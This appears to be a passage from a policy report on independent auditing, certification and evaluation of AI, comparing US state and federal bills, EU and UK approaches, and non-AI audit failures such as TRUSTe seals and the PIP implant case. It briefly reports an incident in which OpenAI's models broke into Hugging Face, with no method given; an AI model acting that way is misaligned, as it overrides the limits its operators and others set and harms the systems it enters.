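In March 2025, McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, with a plan for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, but the plan originally gave developers a strong reason to seek it.

Under that version, certification was an affirmative defence. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the developer could avoid liability by showing that the model had been certified at the time. In May, legislators reduced this to a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the person suing proved otherwise.

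The bill stalled in committee that month. The version that returned in January 2026 dropped the presumption and assigned a state commission to designate IVOs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's sponsor. In August, legislators gave the commission's work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

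A presumption would have made certification valuable enough that a developer might have accepted a demanding assessment to get it. The presumption would also have given developers some certainty about what courts expect, which they otherwise lack because no standard defines how careful an AI developer must be.

But the protection would have depended on how good the certifiers were. Developers would have had a reason to look for the most lenient one, and people injured by a badly assessed model would have found it harder to win compensation. They would also have needed evidence about the model, most of which the developer holds. Dropping the presumption was probably right while there were no agreed standards to certify against, but it leaves developers with less reason to take part.

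The final law keeps a small part of the idea. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury a good report, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed the problem. A certified manufacturer is in a similar position under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Illinois orders annual audits

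Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

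From the same date, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons, and to delay release if the model scores above a threshold. The auditor could pick three releases and check that the tests took place, that someone compared the scores with the threshold, and that a senior manager had the authority to stop the release. If the developer skipped the test once because of a deadline, the auditor would report the missed test and the developer's explanation.

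Developers choose their own thresholds, much as companies choose their own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditor doesn't have to assess whether those thresholds are sensible. A developer that sets a very high threshold and follows its procedures perfectly could get a better report than a cautious developer that misses a deadline.

The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general appear to be entitled only to a redacted version, so perhaps nobody outside the company and its auditor will see the full findings.

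A bad report does not stop a release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The higher amount is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, so the embarrassment of a published failure may matter more than the penalty.

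California and New York have similar laws on frontier developers but don't require audits. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Illinois has no register to help developers find suitable firms.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would go further and require someone to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

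The bill has two levels of outside checking. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is too low for the Illinois law to apply.

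Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

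Judging whether a company's framework is adequate is much harder than checking whether the company kept its promises. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-million chance that the model helps someone start a pandemic. There is no agreed way to estimate that chance, and a tenfold error could reverse the conclusion. But an audit that checks only whether the company kept its promises can't identify a framework that was inadequate from the start.

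After each IVO report, the process would run as follows:

1. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
2. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Commerce Department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

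If the IVO later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes this emergency power as unique.

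The government could see the IVO's unredacted report, unlike in Illinois. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so ignoring the assessment requirement for a month could cost about $30 million.

The bill would also bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms would take on the work, because missing one danger could bankrupt them. With most lawsuits barred, the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

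The assessments would not become compulsory until a year after the department licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. This avoids the EU's problem of requiring assessments before there are assessors, but a slow licensing process would delay the requirement indefinitely.

The sponsors argue for one national standard instead of "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Their earlier discussion draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the clause overriding state safeguards and criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.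 Depending on its final wording, the clause could cancel the Illinois audits before or soon after they begin.

The bill has made little progress. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

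### External evaluators in Europe and professional auditors in Britain

The EU relies on outside evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models, although the AI Act does not require these models to be certified. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Commission's July 2025 code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators measure what a model can do, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the model's developer followed the rules.

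A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that sets unattractive terms could also find that nobody suitable applies.

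Under the code, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill in testing models and good information security. The AI Office has since issued a report on their qualifications. Unlike a notified body, an external evaluator needs no designation from a national authority, so the developer is the first to judge who is qualified.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, Britain's government favoured certifying or registering individual professionals. As a first step, a group of organisations would write a code of ethics and describe the skills auditors need. The government also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods. The roadmap does not require audits. Britain would define auditors' skills before certifying or registering them, whereas California will register auditors whether or not the profession has agreed what they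 should know.

### How far an outside investigation can go

An auditor in Illinois may question a developer's account of its risks, but doesn't have to investigate those risks independently. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the annual audit covers compliance with that rule, so an auditor could ask whether a risk report understated a danger. But the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and an auditor can complete the required report without estimating the risks itself. The adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to use more independent judgement.

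Independent investigation can be expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR relied on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, to provide this access for free. The model METR used came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

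### Whether the rules have come too early

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature", Citizen Portal reported. The chamber's representative told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors, and that a registry without them would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". Customers might well assume that registered auditors are good, even though the state must publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement.

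The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he said businesses would not work without. Financial auditors, however, can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. The bill requires AI auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and no such standards exist for many AI risks.

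BSA, a trade association for software companies, worried that SB 813 would lead California away from international standards and create a designation valid in only one state. Both Californian laws now refer to existing international standards, and SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with them where practicable. A firm might still need a Californian registration, a federal licence and European accreditation to do similar work for the same developer.

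The Chamber is right about the lack of standards, but waiting for them also has a drawback, because auditors learn which questions to ask by doing audits. A public record of their methods and failures would also help legislators write better rules. AB 1405 can provide some of that record through its registry and misconduct reports, though it doesn't require auditors to publish their findings. The Illinois audits should be more informative, since developers have to publish at least a redacted report every year.

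## Whether outside assessment can be trusted when the developer pays

Large frontier developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, much as Tarnwick will normally choose and pay its notified body. Independence rules prohibit the most obvious abuses, such as an assessor having a stake in the client or charging a fee that depends on the result, but the client still decides who gets the next contract.

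Tarnwick could influence the alarm firm without breaking a rule. It could choose the firm because other providers say the firm asks few questions, and could switch to another when the certificate comes up for renewal. It could limit what the firm examines by writing a narrow intended purpose. It could also be slow to hand over the data and the trained model.

Developers of general-purpose models have even more control, because no law gives most of their assessors a right of access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, writes that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is sensible if the developer judges honestly, but a developer with a weak model has a reason not to. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)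 that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is a slight exaggeration, since government institutes also test some models.

None of this proves that paid assessors give bad assessments. The best evidence on that comes from outside AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and Ryan randomly assigned about half to a different system and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

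The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants without warning and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. According to the repeat measurements, 59% did.

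Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the incentives were at fault rather than a few dishonest firms.

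The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because all the plants in the new system got every change. It also concerned a quantity that a second person can remeasure. An engineer could repeat Tarnwick's test of missed faces in much the same way, but two honest assessors might disagree about whether its risk analysis is thorough enough. And European notified bodies may face closer supervision than Gujarat's auditors did, so the false reports there are a poor guide to how often a notified body would mislead anyone. The result is still the strongest evidence available that who chooses and pays the assessor can change the findings.

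### Trust seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private organisation that charged up to $7,999 a year to certify their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to each site with a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's programs to check for spyware.

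| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter rival | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. But about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal gave a visitor a reason to trust the site slightly less.

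Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, where the firms with the most to hide were the keenest to get certified. Bad sites had much to gain from TRUSTe's seal and could get it easily, because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, so the greater complexity of certified sites does not fully explain it.

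TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The two sides were also measuring different things, because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not restrict software downloads or the volume of email. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers make the same mistake when they treat a certificate for an AI management system as proof of a good product.

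TRUSTe's handling of complaints is harder to defend. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman also cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

BBBOnLine's members did better, and industry sources credited its more detailed checks. However, only three of its 287 sites were bad, so the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of bad sites runs from 0.4% to 3.0%. That range includes the 2.5% rate for sites without a TRUSTe seal, so BBBOnLine's members may have been no better than average.

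### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system. PIP told the auditors that it used an approved gel, but from late 2002 it filled implants with a different one. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and the health ministry recommended that women with the implants have them removed.

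TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP systematically hid the evidence and that TÜV Rheinland's task was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud.

The civil courts asked whether the certifier should still have noticed that the implant maker PIP was using unapproved gel. According to a ruling by France's Supreme Court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*, 2023), the auditors had access to accounts showing that PIP bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. The auditors also found serious, repeated faults in sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down and recommended keeping the certificate, while their relationship with PIP grew closer.

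The duties of notified bodies were disputed for years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that, under the rules at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law governs when patients can claim compensation.

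National courts reached different answers:

- In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable, while German courts rejected similar claims, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.
- In 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. The French Supreme Court later overturned that ruling, and in a separate case in February 2021 the same appeal court became the first to find the company liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021)).
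- In May 2023, the French Supreme Court confirmed that the company had failed in its duties, but partly overturned several judgments and sent cases to Lyon.

Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court's 2023 decisions had definitively confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability as certifier, whereas the company stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the earlier judgments. Much of the remaining dispute was about dates. In *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), the Cour de cassation found it contradictory to blame the company for PIP's CE marking from April 2001, given that the fraud began in late 2002 and auditors should have noticed the discrepancies in November 2004. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further French rulings from 2024 on a certifier's liability for not making unannounced inspections.

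PIP's fees may not have caused the failure, since an auditor on a government salary could also have failed to notice that the gel was missing. But the auditors did grow closer to their client, as one would expect in a long commercial relationship. The case also shows how an assessor with a narrow task can be excused from looking at the product.

EU medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least every five years, with tests on samples. The AI Act requires only "periodic audits" and allows but does not require further tests. A surprise check of software could be cheap. The alarm firm could ask the concert hall, without telling Tarnwick, for the digital fingerprint of its installed version and compare it with that of the certified version.

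### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the percentage of one group that the tool selects divided by the percentage it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

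For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. If a recruiter gives the tool's score no more weight than any other factor, the employer can conclude that the law does not apply and doesn't have to tell anyone.

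Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results decided that their tools were not covered.

In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The department responsible had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases. The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so they are unlikely to complain.

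The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, cites this law in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An honest auditor could not have fixed that, because the employer decided whether to have an audit at all. The AI Act handles a similar decision somewhat better, because a provider that claims an exemption for a system on the Annex III list has to register it, so an authority at least knows which systems to check.

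### Evaluators who depend on AI companies

The organisations that test the most capable AI models are often small. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this puts them at risk of depending directly on money from the companies whose products they evaluate.

In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum asks all frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Under the proposed conditions, a developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full control over what it publishes. The letter also asks each developer to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder to hide one unwelcome result.

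*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a fictional evaluator whose sister offers him a well-paid job at the company he is evaluating.

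Better disclosure could close most of those gaps. Bak-Coleman's argument about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get to test the next model, and without access it has little to evaluate. Even a charity that accepts no money from developers has this problem. METR, for instance, needed free access from OpenAI to investigate the company. Bak-Coleman has shown that such pressure could exist, but not that it has changed a particular report.

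### Whether reputation keeps assessors honest

Certifiers reasonably reply that a certificate is worth paying for only if buyers trust it, so a certifier that passes bad products will eventually lose its customers. It may also lose its accreditation, and a large certifier that favors one client risks its business with thousands of others.

Edelman's study directly tests the first part, and the result is discouraging. By his measure, the share of TRUSTe-certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 61 in July 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. He judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that buyers learn slowly, which lets a certifier benefit for years from the reputation of its first clients. BBBOnLine, which was stricter, had a backlog of applicants and a slow approval process, attracted few sites, and closed its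 privacy seal to new applicants.

Reputation should do more to keep certifiers careful where buyers discover mistakes quickly. If certified software flagged hundreds of innocent visitors, the concert hall would notice within a week and might blame the certifier as well as Tarnwick. It would probably never learn how many banned people the software missed. The alarm firm therefore has more to lose by being careless about false alarms than about misses.

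The auditors in Gujarat and the notified body in the PIP case had official approval, but this did not prevent the failures. Supervisors can check an assessor's procedures and training and still not know whether its findings are true. The Gujarat experiment supports a more demanding kind of supervision, because auditors became more accurate when someone repeated their measurements and the auditors no longer depended on the plant for their fee.

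The weakest argument for trusting assessors paid by developers is that they want repeat business. In most of these schemes, the repeat customer is the company being assessed, so the assessor has a reason to be lenient. It would have a reason to be strict if buyers or insurers hired it instead.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned assessors | The developer can't shop for a lenient one | The assessor may not know the technology well |
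| Pooled fees | No assessor depends on one client's payment | Someone has to set the fee and run the fund |
| Spot re-testing | Assessors risk exposure if they report falsely | Works only for findings that others can reproduce |
| Published reports | Buyers and researchers can find errors | Trade secrets, and information that helps attackers |
| Liability for assessors | Careless work becomes expensive | Fewer firms offer assessments, at higher prices |
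| Legal protection for independent researchers | People the developer did not hire can test | Attackers may pretend to be researchers |

The EU already assigns assessors in a limited way for biometric systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, though the provider still pays the notified body directly. Extending this to every biometric system would be difficult at first. If only two notified bodies understand face recognition, choosing between them at random offers little protection, and the one chosen may have a year's backlog.

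A pooled fee would remove the other half of the conflict. Tarnwick would pay the same amount into a fund whichever firm did the work, and the fund would pay the firm. The fee has to cover thorough testing, or assessors will save money by doing less of it, but a high flat fee would burden small providers. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would combine funding with accreditation. The European think tank interface wants the Commission's AI Office to accredit evaluators of general-purpose models, and wants the EU and its member states to support the market with grants and competitions. Public money would reduce dependence on developers, but governments that use or promote AI may also prefer favourable results.

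Spot re-testing is probably the best value of these measures. If an authority repeats a random fifth of all assessments, a certifier that wrongly passes five products has about a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-tested (1 − 0.8⁵). To re-test Tarnwick's software, the authority would need its own volunteers, and enough of them to tell a false report from chance variation. For a frontier model, it would also need access to the exact version the first assessor tested.

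Published reports are useful only if readers know which reports are missing. New York required employers to publish reports but had no list of the employers that should have done so. Edelman suggested the smaller step of making certifiers publish the complaints they receive about the companies they certify. Anyone could then have easily found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints and required no changes.

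He also suggested that certifiers should be liable for their most serious negligent mistakes. This can work slowly. In the PIP case, courts were still ruling on the certifier's liability 14 years after the fraud was discovered. Even so, the threat of such claims gives other notified bodies a reason to check purchase records. The FRONTIER Act would instead shield licensed assessors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which makes the other remedies more important.

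Independent researchers avoid the conflict of interest almost entirely, because the developer has no contract to withdraw. TRUSTe did not commission Edelman's study, and he notes that when violations by certified sites came to light, the proof came from outside complaints, not TRUSTe. AI companies' terms of use can forbid the tests these researchers want to run, and a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith, follow set rules and give the developer time to fix what they find. Independent researchers would still see only what an ordinary user sees, so they could supplement an assessor who has access to the training data but not replace one.

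These remedies improve the audit report, but someone still has to act on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the warning and used to lead responsible AI work at Meta, wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The plants in Gujarat had a reason to change because their audit reports went to a regulator that could shut them down.
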